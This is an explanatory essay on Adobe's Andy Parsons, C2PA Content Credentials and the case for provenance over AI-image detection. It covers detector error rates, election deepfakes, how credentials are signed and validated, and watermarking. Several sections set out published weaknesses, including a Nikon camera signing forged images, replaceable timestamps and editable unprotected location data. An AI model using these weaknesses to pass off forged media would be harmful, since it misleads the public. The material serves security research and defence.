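# Andy Parsons on Content Credentials and C2PA provenance for AI media

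## Andy Parsons and the argument for provenance over detection

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. Metadata is information stored in a media file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and the camera model. Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of media; it does not show that what the media depicts is true. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a membership group that Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, launched in 2019 to promote tools for recording provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe co-founded in 2021, publishes an open technical standard for those records. A Content Credential is a record that follows the C2PA standard and carries a digital signature, so that software can tell whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed.

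Andy Parsons leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and has made the case for these records to the US Senate, in interviews and at trade events. He believes society will get further by helping honest people show where their media came from than by relying on detection software, which estimates from the media itself whether AI made or altered it.

### Parsons, the CAI and Adobe's interests

Parsons worked in several other fields before turning to media provenance. A speaker biography from NAB Show, a trade fair for broadcasters, lists a degree in electrical engineering, a master's in jazz composition and some years as a professional jazz musician. Parsons then co-founded Happify (later Twill Health), a digital-health company, and served as chief technology officer of McKinsey Academy, the consulting firm's education platform. According to ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington,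 Parsons also founded Workframe, a project-management platform for commercial architecture, which was sold in 2019.

Adobe hired Parsons soon afterwards as the CAI's head of engineering. In *Welcome Andy Parsons*, an introductory post on the CAI's site, Parsons named Twitter and The New York Times as founding partners. Parsons's title was senior director of the CAI for years; 2026 biographies list it as Global Head of Content Authenticity. Parsons sits on C2PA's steering committee and co-chairs the task force for its Conformance Program, which certifies products. TIME included Parsons in its 2025 list of the most influential people in AI.

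C2PA writes the standard, and the CAI recruits companies and newsrooms to use it. Microsoft co-founded C2PA after its researchers had prototyped a way to certify that a news report reached its audience unaltered. The CAI had about 2,000 members in late 2023, and Adobe Research now puts the figure above 6,000.

Adobe also sells the technology that makes the problem worse. It launched Firefly, its own image generator, in 2023, and customers made more than three billion images with it in eight months. TIME (2026) reported that Adobe's recurring revenue from AI had tripled in a year. Adobe sells authenticity as a product too, and Parsons presented its "Content Authenticity for Enterprise" offering at a webinar for business customers (Adobe, 2026). The photographer Brian Palmer (2025) credits Adobe for starting the CAI but objects that the company was also selling photorealistic AI images of the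 wars in Ukraine and Gaza through its stock library at the time. A remedy under which AI editing stays normal and people disclose it suits Adobe's business, though this doesn't make Parsons's argument wrong.

### The Senate statement of November 2023

Parsons made the argument most fully in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written statement for a Senate forum on AI and elections, dated 8 November 2023. He began with two harms. The first is that people believe fakes, such as the video of President Zelensky ordering Ukrainian troops to surrender, or the market-moving picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. The second is that once people know fakes exist, they may stop believing what is real.

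Parsons then rejected the usual remedy, saying "detection is not the answer". Detectors misclassify content too often for the public to rely on them. Their verdicts also tend to come after millions of people have seen the fake, and "You can't retract lies at scale."

Parsons expected most media to contain some AI-generated pixels before long, so even a perfect AI detector would not tell viewers which images to trust. Suppose a candidate uses AI to clear a distracting background from a real photo of herself shaking hands with voters. The label "AI" alone would not help a viewer decide whether to trust the picture, since the handshake did happen. Parsons's alternative is a record of who made the image, what tools they used and how it was edited, which viewers can open and judge for themselves.

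The last step is for the public to learn to expect credentials on important news, so that when people meet important content without one, "they will know to be skeptical". Parsons called this the state "we must achieve", and asked Congress for laws to help bring it about. Liars will not volunteer an honest record, so credentials can only work against lies if people are suspicious of content that lacks them.

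Parsons's hostility to detection developed later than the rest of the argument. In the introductory post of about early 2020, Parsons already described detection as an "escalating arms race", but listed it with education and attribution as one of three pillars of online trust. The case for provenance has changed little. On a June 2023 podcast, summarised in Stride's *Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative* (2023), Parsons argued that people gain more from learning what to trust than from proving falsehoods. In Shibu's *This Is How to Separate Fact From AI Fiction During Election Season* (2024), Parsons hoped for a "chain of trust" that would "allow the good actors to be trusted".

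Parsons's account of what the system needs did change. In early 2024 Parsons told an analyst, in Futurum Group's *Generative AI Spurs Adobe's Investment In Digital Content Transparency*, that signed metadata would probably need help from fingerprints and watermarks, which can reconnect a file with a lost record. Parsons saw universal adoption as a bigger problem than the technology. By 2025 the pitch to artists was about credit, and Dezeen quoted Parsons on the "attribution power" that a new Adobe app gives them. Credit was already a theme in the first post, but it has become more prominent as talk of deepfakes has declined a little.

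### How often detectors are wrong

A detector that sounds accurate can be nearly useless for screening everything that people upload. Suppose 1% of one million uploads are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real items. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 real items, so only about one in six of its 59,000 flags would be correct. Even catching every fake would barely improve that fraction, because real items so outnumber fakes that most flags would still be false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more.

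Detectors that have been tested do worse than this hypothetical one on at least one of the two rates. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for some claim, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, the ten conventional image detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

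Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, tested 36 detectors, commercial ones included, on 100 images that they had picked for difficulty. The leader, Neural Defend, caught 98.7% of the fakes it judged but also flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Put into the same hypothetical million, the rates give these results:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
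|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Average conventional detector (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2,760 | 114,800 | 2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 6,000 | 15,500 | 28% |
| Neural Defend (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 98.7% | 14.3% | 9,870 | 141,400 | 7% |

The last row is very uncertain because the test included only 21 real images. Neural Defend's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from a few per cent to a third, and it would probably be lower on everyday photographs, since these images were hard. Three other commercial tools in the same test flagged none of the real images but missed between 65% and 75% of the fakes.

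Detectors tend to do well on collections that researchers build in the laboratory and worse on the images people post. One detector that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on fakes and on real photographs) across eight older benchmarks, but 61% on theirs. Detectors are particularly weak on small edits, which leave nearly every pixel authentic. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

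Detectors also have trouble with political deepfakes. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents on social media. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so guessing would score 50%. The best tools from universities and government reached about 75% on images and 74% on video. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled, especially with video.

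Parsons was right about public use in 2023, and the figures from 2025 and 2026 still support his claim. But a detector that fails as a filter for the whole internet can still work tolerably well as one piece of evidence about a suspicious item. If an editor already has reason to suspect a photograph and thinks it is as likely fake as real, the same detector, which catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, will be right 95% of the time when it flags one.

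Researchers at Microsoft, which has a stake in C2PA, take roughly this position. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) treat detectors as a complement to provenance. They speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research that found off-the-shelf tools had precision below 70% on difficult material. Deliberate attacks have reduced some detectors' catch rates to under 30%. However, when Microsoft trained a detector on attack images, the success rate of such attacks fell from 41% to 2%.

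Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining misses do more damage. They would keep detectors for forensic experts, as a last resort when every other method has failed, and as the main defence against fakes from open-source or custom-built models. That last use is a large exception to "detection is not the answer", because a determined deceiver would pick those models.

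### Whether labels must come too late

Parsons's point about timing is weaker than his point about errors. A platform can run a detector before a fake spreads. Deshmukh and colleagues measured Neural Defend at 175 milliseconds per image, fast enough to check a picture at upload, though another commercial service took 22 seconds. Platforms are held back from acting on instant verdicts by detector errors, which would wrongly flag too many genuine posts.

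Human verification is slow. Yu and colleagues note that people may discover a subtle edit only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains the change. A credential avoids this delay because it is in the file before the first viewer opens it. But this helps only with media whose makers signed it. Someone still has to debunk unsigned fakes, and that will take as long as before.

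### What a viewer learns from the label "AI"

An unplanned test of the handshake example came in November 2026, when The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper, at least for now. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reports that the email warned that AI features in the new version work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave metadata that identifies a photograph as AI-generated. *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the email came from the paper's director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and a deputy, Josh Haner.

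The metadata comes from Adobe's own use of C2PA. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe's apps automatically write a C2PA label whenever someone uses what the company calls a qualifying generative AI tool. Adobe describes the labels as a legal requirement, and users cannot switch them off. In 2023, Parsons told senators that credentials were opt-in. If the candidate used such a tool to tidy her background today, the app would probably add the label whether or not she wanted it.

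The episode supports Parsons's premise, because a news photograph with one small repair and a scene that never happened can both end up labeled "AI". Young and colleagues expect the line between cosmetic and editorial changes to stay hard to draw as phones and editing software add AI touches to most pictures. The episode is more awkward for Parsons's remedy. In theory the full record lets a reader see that the edit was trivial, but the Times, a founding partner of the CAI, preferred to keep the label off its photographs altogether. Its editors evidently did not want to count on readers opening the record. However, the Times also has strict rules against manipulating photos, and one newspaper's precaution does not show how readers behave.

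### Doubt as the default

Deshmukh and colleagues object that credentials are voluntary, so deceivers need not sign anything, and that credentials give no protection against unmarked material, for which detectors are the only recourse. Parsons answers that deceivers do not have to take part, because if honest people sign their media, the public can learn to doubt the rest.

How well that works depends almost entirely on how many honest people sign, and a large share would have to. If 5% of the honest items in the hypothetical million had a valid credential and, generously, no fake ever did, the unsigned items would include 10,000 fakes and 940,500 honest items. About 1.1% of the unsigned items would be fake, compared with 1% of the whole million, so a viewer would learn almost nothing from a missing credential.

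If 90% of honest items have a credential, fakes make up 9% of the unsigned items, so a missing credential is useful evidence that an item is fake. But a public that doubted everything unsigned would doubt 99,000 honest items, twice as many as the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged. The two numbers would match only if adoption reached 95%.

This comparison is a little unfair to Parsons, who applied the rule only to important content and asked for skepticism, which is milder than a verdict of "fake". It also suggests that the rule could work soonest within a single agency or newspaper, where management can bring adoption close to 100%. If the Associated Press signed every picture it issued, an unsigned "AP photo" would deserve suspicion even if few people elsewhere used credentials.

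Outside such institutions, the lack of credentials hurts honest bystanders. Fstoppers' *Content Credentials (Probably) Won't Save Photojournalism* describes a hypothetical editor at the Times who needs a phone picture from someone at the scene of an event. The editor will have to take it without a credential because ordinary people do not use them. Young and colleagues worry that the public may discredit legitimate media that lacks provenance, and recommend work on display and media literacy to prevent this. Lin and colleagues fear that once platforms label some items, users will trust unlabelled ones. Different people could make these opposite mistakes about the same post.

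A source can sign a file and still mislead people. A valid credential shows who signed the file, but Young and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove the content true. Parsons accepts this and leaves the decision to the viewer: "Trust is between humans and organizations." In *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly call provenance necessary infrastructure that cannot settle what people believe.

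Provenance does have an advantage over detection when genuine footage is presented in a false context. In May 2024, a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration spread in right-wing circles online. Verdict reports that it looked fake because her lips were out of sync with the words, but it was a real, nine-year-old video that people were passing off as recent. A surviving record of its date could have exposed the deception, which even a perfect detector would have missed because the video was authentic.

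Credentials also protect real media against claims that it is fake. Young and colleagues describe a trick in which someone makes a near-copy of a real photograph with an image generator, then uses a detector's correct flagging of the copy to discredit the original. They consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy defence.

### The 2024 elections

Parsons tied the Senate statement closely to the 2024 elections, then a year away. He called the moment "pivotal", warned of false content "at mass scale" and urged Congress to act at once.

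The year did not go that way. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Many of these were campaigns improving their own material, and one was a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. (The essay first claimed that most of the uses were not deceptive, and the pair later corrected this to half.) They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been replicated without AI, by hiring an impersonator or a Photoshop expert, at a cost of no more than a few hundred dollars.

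"Cheap fakes", made by slowing down, cutting or mislabelling ordinary footage, also appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election, according to a News Literacy Project count cited by Kapoor and Narayanan.

The best-known deepfake of the American campaign was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. Its maker needed 20 minutes and one dollar, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated it on that scale, and AI did not drive the two big false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

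*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests that one reason for the restraint was the legal and reputational risk of hidden deception. Because of that risk, influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional. Journalists and fact-checkers had expected more deception.

These reviews count known cases, so they would miss a deepfake that fooled everybody. A count of fakes also cannot show how often politicians got away with dismissing real evidence as AI, a danger that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge and set aside. Daniel Schiff, a co-author of the Purdue detector study, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and hardening misleading views of candidates.

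The forecast was too pessimistic, at least for the tools of 2024. The prevalence of fakes made without AI weakens the case for AI detectors more than the case for provenance, because a record of dates and edits could expose a slowed-down or recycled clip, while a search for AI traces would find nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why the fakes succeeded is a bigger problem for Parsons. They argue that political misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so even poor-quality fakes can succeed. Those viewers are the least likely to open a credential or to mind that one is missing.

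## How a Content Credential is signed and checked, and where the checks fail

When a reader opens a credential, a program called a validator checks the signature and reports a result. How far the reader can trust that result depends on what the camera signed, what the validator checks and who vouches for the signing key.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes a manifest, the data structure that holds the credential. In a worked example from C2PA's technical specification, the manifest contains information about the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and some hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same code.

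The standard calls the manifest's statements assertions. The camera lists their hashes in a summary called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but creating a signature requires the private key. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the assertion. If they rewrite the assertion to fit, the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and they cannot sign a new claim in the camera's name without its private key.

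A public key is only a number, so the reader's software also needs a way to identify its owner. A signing certificate is a document in which a recognised authority ties the key to a company, product or device. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the type also used for secure websites and signed PDFs. Nikon, for instance, had customers request one through its cloud service and load it onto the camera. A higher authority may vouch for the one that issued the certificate, and the validator follows this chain upwards until it reaches an entry on C2PA's trust list. People can make their own certificates, but a validator that follows the rules will not trust them. The trust list held 26 certificates when the software engineer Sean Goedecke looked.

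The camera or its software can also get a timestamp from an independent authority, though C2PA doesn't require one. The timestamp is a signed statement that the signature existed at a given time. After the certificate expires, a validator can use the timestamp to confirm that the signature was made before the expiry.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The editing software keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which lists the edits, contains a hash of the new version and points back to the first. The software signs this manifest with its own certificate, and each later edit can add another manifest.

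The reader's validator starts with the newest manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification has it check the signature and any timestamp, then the assertions, the older manifests and the picture itself. Checking whether the issuer has revoked (cancelled) the certificate is optional. The validator can't check the older manifests as thoroughly as the newest. It can confirm that nobody has altered the camera's statements, but it can't check the original pixels against the camera's hash because the file no longer contains them. The reader has to trust the editing software for that, with the thumbnail as a rough check.

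### What the result tells a reader

When every check passes, the validator can conclude that the holder of an approved key signed these statements, and that nobody has since changed them or the protected parts of the file. The statements may still be false. A failed check means that something changed after signing, or that the certificate is no longer acceptable. A forger may have made the change, but so may harmless software that resized the picture and left the old record in place. The validator can't conclude anything from a missing record, because most pictures never had one and anyone can delete one.

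Parsons told senators that the signed information is "indelibly part of the content" and that if anyone tampers with it, "the tampering will be evident". According to C2PA's own security document, the design does not protect against someone removing the manifest completely. Parsons's promise therefore applies only when a forger alters a picture and leaves its manifest attached. A forger would do better to delete the manifest, because the fake would then look like any other picture without a credential. Parsons knew this, and in the same statement he proposed watermarks and image matching to recover lost manifests.

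Parsons also compared credentials to "a nutrition label for digital content". This describes the aim well, since both tell people what went into a product and leave the choice to them. But regulators enforce food labelling laws and can test what is in the packet. C2PA approves the authorities that vouch for signers, and nobody routinely tests what the signers state about each picture.

### An outside security analysis

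*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) is the most thorough independent test so far. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Neal Krawetz runs the forensics company Hacker Factor and is a long-standing critic of C2PA, and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The study does not represent NSA policy. Guidance the agency wrote with Australian partners (NSA, 2025) presents Content Credentials as one way to establish the source and editing history of media.

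The team examined version 2.2 of the specification and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program, ran sample files through several public validators, and tested Google's Pixel 10 phone. They also carried out the first formal analysis of the protocol. In such an analysis, researchers describe every message between camera, timestamp authority and validator precisely enough for software to work out how an attacker could interfere and what each party can still be sure of afterwards.

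They judged C2PA against five goals, two that its specifications state and three that they consider essential for any such system:

| Goal | Who set it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect tampering with the credential |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect changes to the file, except in parts the signer left unprotected |
| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | Camera and validator agree on the timestamp |
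| Validator consistency | The researchers | Validators using the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Validators can detect a change anywhere in the file |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. The signatures do appear to work, since the formal analysis found that cameras and validators agree strongly on the signed assertions. That February, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) announced a talk on the same research and wrote that C2PA "achieves its limited goal that assertions of provenance are tamper-evident".

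The April verdict is harsher because it allows for an attacker with a compromised key. Validators don't have to check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, so that attacker can forge any statement about any file, and all five goals fail. The first goal still appears to hold against an attacker without a key.

### The Nikon forgery

Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6III camera in firmware released on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack then found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Horshack first had it sign an image from a second camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature and certificate were genuine, but the signed information about where the picture came from was false.

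Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told customers by email that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, and that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". By 22 September, Horshack's forgeries failed validation when the validator was set to check for revoked certificates, but the available tools did not do this by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default.

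The problem remained in 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues checked an AI image signed by Horshack's camera with two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation.

The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and say that Adobe's result came more than six months later. The two claims cannot both be right, because their summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. According to Nikon's email and Horshack's test, the revocation happened in September, seven months before the summary, so the researchers probably got the month wrong rather than the interval.

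Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to lenses, exposure and autofocus in an October 2026 update, but no further fix for the camera's provenance function.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Under the only method it permits, the validator asks the issuing authority about a single certificate, so the authority could learn that someone is examining a picture from a particular camera. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have validators download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves, which tells the authority much less. C2PA forbids such lists. They grow over time and go out of date between downloads, but the ban is hard to defend because validators often don't check for revocation at all without them.

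### Dates and places

A record can expose recycled footage, such as the old video of Rachael Maskell, only if it reliably shows when and where the footage was filmed. The study found weaknesses on both points.

The timestamp certifies the camera's signature, but nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. When the researchers did this to a test image, validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. Some validators may also accept two conflicting timestamps. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement from one should only make a file look newer than it is, but that would still help someone pass off an old video as recent. The researchers propose putting evidence of the date inside the signed data, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

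The weakness with location data comes from the exclusion range, C2PA's term for the parts of a file that the signer leaves out of the hash. The signer has to exclude a manifest stored inside the file, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. C2PA also lets the signer exclude other metadata, so that a photographer can later remove a sensitive location without invalidating the credential.

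Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS location in this unprotected part. The researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photos, and Proofmode Verify, another certified validator, did not flag the change and displayed the false location. The image itself was still protected. C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at its highest level of assurance, and the researchers agreed that the phone complied with the specification, so the fault lies mainly in what the specification permits. They suggest using additional signatures so that people can remove a location but not rewrite it. In the meantime, validators could at least mark which details the signature does not cover.

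Strong file integrity is the most debatable of the researchers' added goals, because C2PA deliberately gave it up to allow this kind of removal. But a reader who sees a location in a verification tool will reasonably assume the tool has verified it.

### A genuine picture that stopped passing

Validation can also fail for unaltered files from honest publishers. An image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, passed validation in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in both the CAI's Verify site and Adobe's Inspect tool. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that some signed media become unverifiable within months.

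Under an early version of the specification, a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, and sets retention periods of about two years for political advertisements and some financial records. A credential that fails sooner is of little use as evidence in those settings. It could also do harm, because people who have learned to distrust broken credentials would distrust an authentic public record whose credential had failed.

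Adobe's tool thus accepted a forgery from a revoked camera and rejected a genuine image from a state government. Parsons had faulted detectors for misclassifying content. Two cases are too few to show how often validators go wrong. These errors also have identifiable causes that C2PA and its members could fix, while a detector's mistakes are much harder to trace and correct.

### Certification and C2PA's response

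C2PA created the Conformance Program to stop products from contradicting one another. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, Parsons wrote that the program "ensures that implementations of the standard behave consistently and predictably", and that confidence in an ecosystem comes from "verifiable behavior".

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the program relied largely on companies' own reports of compliance, did not examine how products work or their source code, and set no security requirements for validators. The disagreement over the Nikon forgery is direct evidence against the description given by Parsons, who co-chairs the program's task force. But Parsons was writing at the start of the year, before the study came out, and the researchers examined a very early version of the program, which may have become stricter since.

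Parsons also saw credentials moving from "supported" to "relied upon". The study concludes that nobody should rely on them yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

C2PA, Adobe and Parsons do not seem to have answered the study publicly in any detail. But version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, as did the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns and still did not require validators to check for revocation. C2PA says its security work is ongoing and expects it to change as threats do.

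Goedecke is less critical and considers the system fairly robust except against physical attacks on cameras. The mathematics of the signatures does seem sound. Most of the fixes Golaszewski and colleagues want are rule changes, such as mandatory revocation checks and independent audits of certified products. C2PA could adopt these without new cryptography, though cameras and validators already in use would need updates.

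### Apple's Reference Image

Stricter validators would limit the damage from a flaw like Nikon's, but they would not stop a camera from signing a picture that its sensor never captured. In September 2026, Apple launched a system designed to prevent this on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) argues that earlier cameras sign a picture only after their software has processed it, which lets an attacker feed in false pixels or alter real ones beforehand.

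In Apple's optional Reference Image mode, the main camera's sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives it. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average. The last one before the shot marks the earliest time the photograph could have been taken, and another requested after the shot marks the latest. Both become part of the signed record, which Apple calls a secure digital negative. The gap between them is wider if the phone has no connection.

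Raw sensor data must be processed before it can be viewed as a picture, and *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how Apple does this. Sam Gregory works at the human-rights group WITNESS and has contributed to C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. If the photographer chooses, the phone sends the negative to Apple's cloud servers, which check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer or the phone.

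The servers also run an AI model that scores how physically plausible the raw data is for an Apple sensor. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures. Apple has in effect put a detector inside a provenance system. The detector examines raw data from known hardware and serves only as a backup.

A Reference Image is therefore better evidence that a real sensor recorded its pixels within a stated period. Apple's design should block the kind of forgery that got past Nikon's camera, and it ties the time to the picture more firmly than C2PA does. But this evidence depends heavily on Apple, which certifies the sensors, runs the servers and signs the final image. The system is also new, so outside researchers have had little time to look for flaws. Revocation will help only if the software displaying the pictures checks for it,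 as the Nikon case showed.

A sensor signature also does not prove that the scene was real. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that someone could photograph a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not say whether its fraud checks look for this. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports restrictions on the feature's launch in China and the EU.

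Unlike a Reference Image, a C2PA credential can name the newspaper or company that signed a file, list the edits and the tools used to make them, and record that a picture came from an AI generator. It also works for video, sound and documents, and any company can implement it. If Parsons's candidate had taken her handshake photograph in Apple's mode, voters could compare the tidied version with the original and see the clutter she removed. A C2PA record could show which software removed it and that her campaign signed the result, but voters would have to trust the camera and the editing software that the original came from a real scene.

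## Watermarks, fingerprints and credit for creators

A picture loses its credential when someone takes a screenshot of it or uploads it to a website that strips metadata. People often ask Parsons about screenshots, according to *Adobe's Andy Parsons discusses efforts to combat disinformation* (Watson, 2024).

Adobe's answer is the durable Content Credential, which adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint so that software can find a lost record. The watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, and it can carry an identifier. The fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from how the media looks or sounds, so near-identical copies have matching fingerprints.

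### Recovering a lost credential

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes the process. The newspaper's software would first hide a watermark in the picture of the flooded street. The watermark would contain a short identifier and a pointer to an online store. The software would then compute the picture's fingerprint, add the identifier and fingerprint to the manifest, and sign the manifest. It would put one copy of the manifest in the file and another in the store.

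Suppose a reader finds the picture on a site that has removed the metadata. The reader's software decodes the watermark, fetches the stored manifest and computes the fingerprint again. If the new fingerprint is close enough to the one in the manifest, the software checks the signature and displays the record. Comparing fingerprints is meant to catch people who copy a watermark from a trusted picture into a different one. The signature covers the stored fingerprint, so they cannot change it to fit the new picture.

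The store is necessary because a watermark holds very little data. In *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, Collomosse and Parsons (2024) describe Adobe's watermark, TrustMark, which holds about 100 bits. TrustMark uses 28 of those bits to correct up to four errors. The remaining 72 are enough for more than four sextillion different identifiers, but not for even a short manifest.

| Part | What it adds | How it fails |
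|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | A detailed history that nobody can alter unnoticed | Anyone can delete it, and some websites do so automatically |
| Invisible watermark | An identifier that survives most cropping, compression and screenshots | Attackers can erase it or copy it into another picture |
| Fingerprint | A way to recognise media with nothing hidden in it, so there is nothing to remove | Different pictures can match, by accident or by design |
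| Online store | A second copy of the manifest | Recovery fails if the copy is missing or the store is offline |

### Why fingerprints confirm better than they search

Software can also search the store by fingerprint alone, which would help when the watermark is gone. But false matches become more common as the store grows. Suppose it holds ten billion items, and two unrelated pictures match by accident once in a billion comparisons. Each search compares the picture with every item, so it returns about ten false matches on average. Even if the search also finds the right record, only about one result in eleven is correct. To limit false matches to one search in a hundred, the designers would have to cut the error rate to one in a trillion comparisons.

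A watermark avoids most of this problem because it identifies a single record. The software then makes only one comparison, with a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental match.

Adobe does use fingerprints to search, and computes them for many millions of Firefly images a day. Collomosse and Parsons trained the fingerprinting network to ignore resizing and compression but to produce a different fingerprint when someone edits what the picture shows. A second neural network then compares the picture with each candidate on a shortlist, which they found essential for excluding false matches at scale. They still consider fingerprints alone impractical for web browsing. A browser could not tell whether a picture had lost its record or never had one, so it would have to look up every picture without metadata. Those lookups would be a heavy load and could reveal what people were looking at.

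### Microsoft's test of the combination

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three techniques, allowing for attacks and errors. They assumed that a secure online service had made and signed the media. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one originally signed and that nobody had changed the signer's statements.

In 16 of the 20, a valid manifest was still attached to the file. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. In two of those four, the manifest attached to the file did not match it, so a watermark can also help when someone has swapped one manifest for another. The certainty comes from the hash in every case. If software finds a watermark but the hash does not match, Young and colleagues rate the result as low confidence.

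Young and colleagues reject fingerprints as a way to reach high confidence because different files can match and attackers can engineer matches. A small edit may also change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Large databases are expensive, especially if they keep thumbnails for people to check. They would still give fingerprint matches to forensic investigators, who can compare the pictures themselves.

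This standard creates a problem for Parsons's answer about screenshots. A screenshot is a new file, so its hash will not match the one in the stored manifest. Recompressing a picture for a website also changes its hash, even if nobody can see the difference. Under Microsoft's approach, the recovered record would count as low confidence, and Young and colleagues suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Adobe's approach would display the record once the fingerprints matched.

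Microsoft's rule is safer, but it would hide many of the records that durable credentials are meant to recover. A reasonable compromise is to show the record as a probable match, next to a thumbnail of the original. Young and colleagues allow for lower-confidence results if tools distinguish them clearly. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommends storing thumbnails for this kind of check.

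### Open and secret watermarks

Adobe published TrustMark as open-source software. Parsons told Watson that the company could have patented some of its watermarking technology but wanted others to adopt it. IPTC objects that people can easily reverse an open watermark, so TrustMark protects only against accidental loss of metadata.

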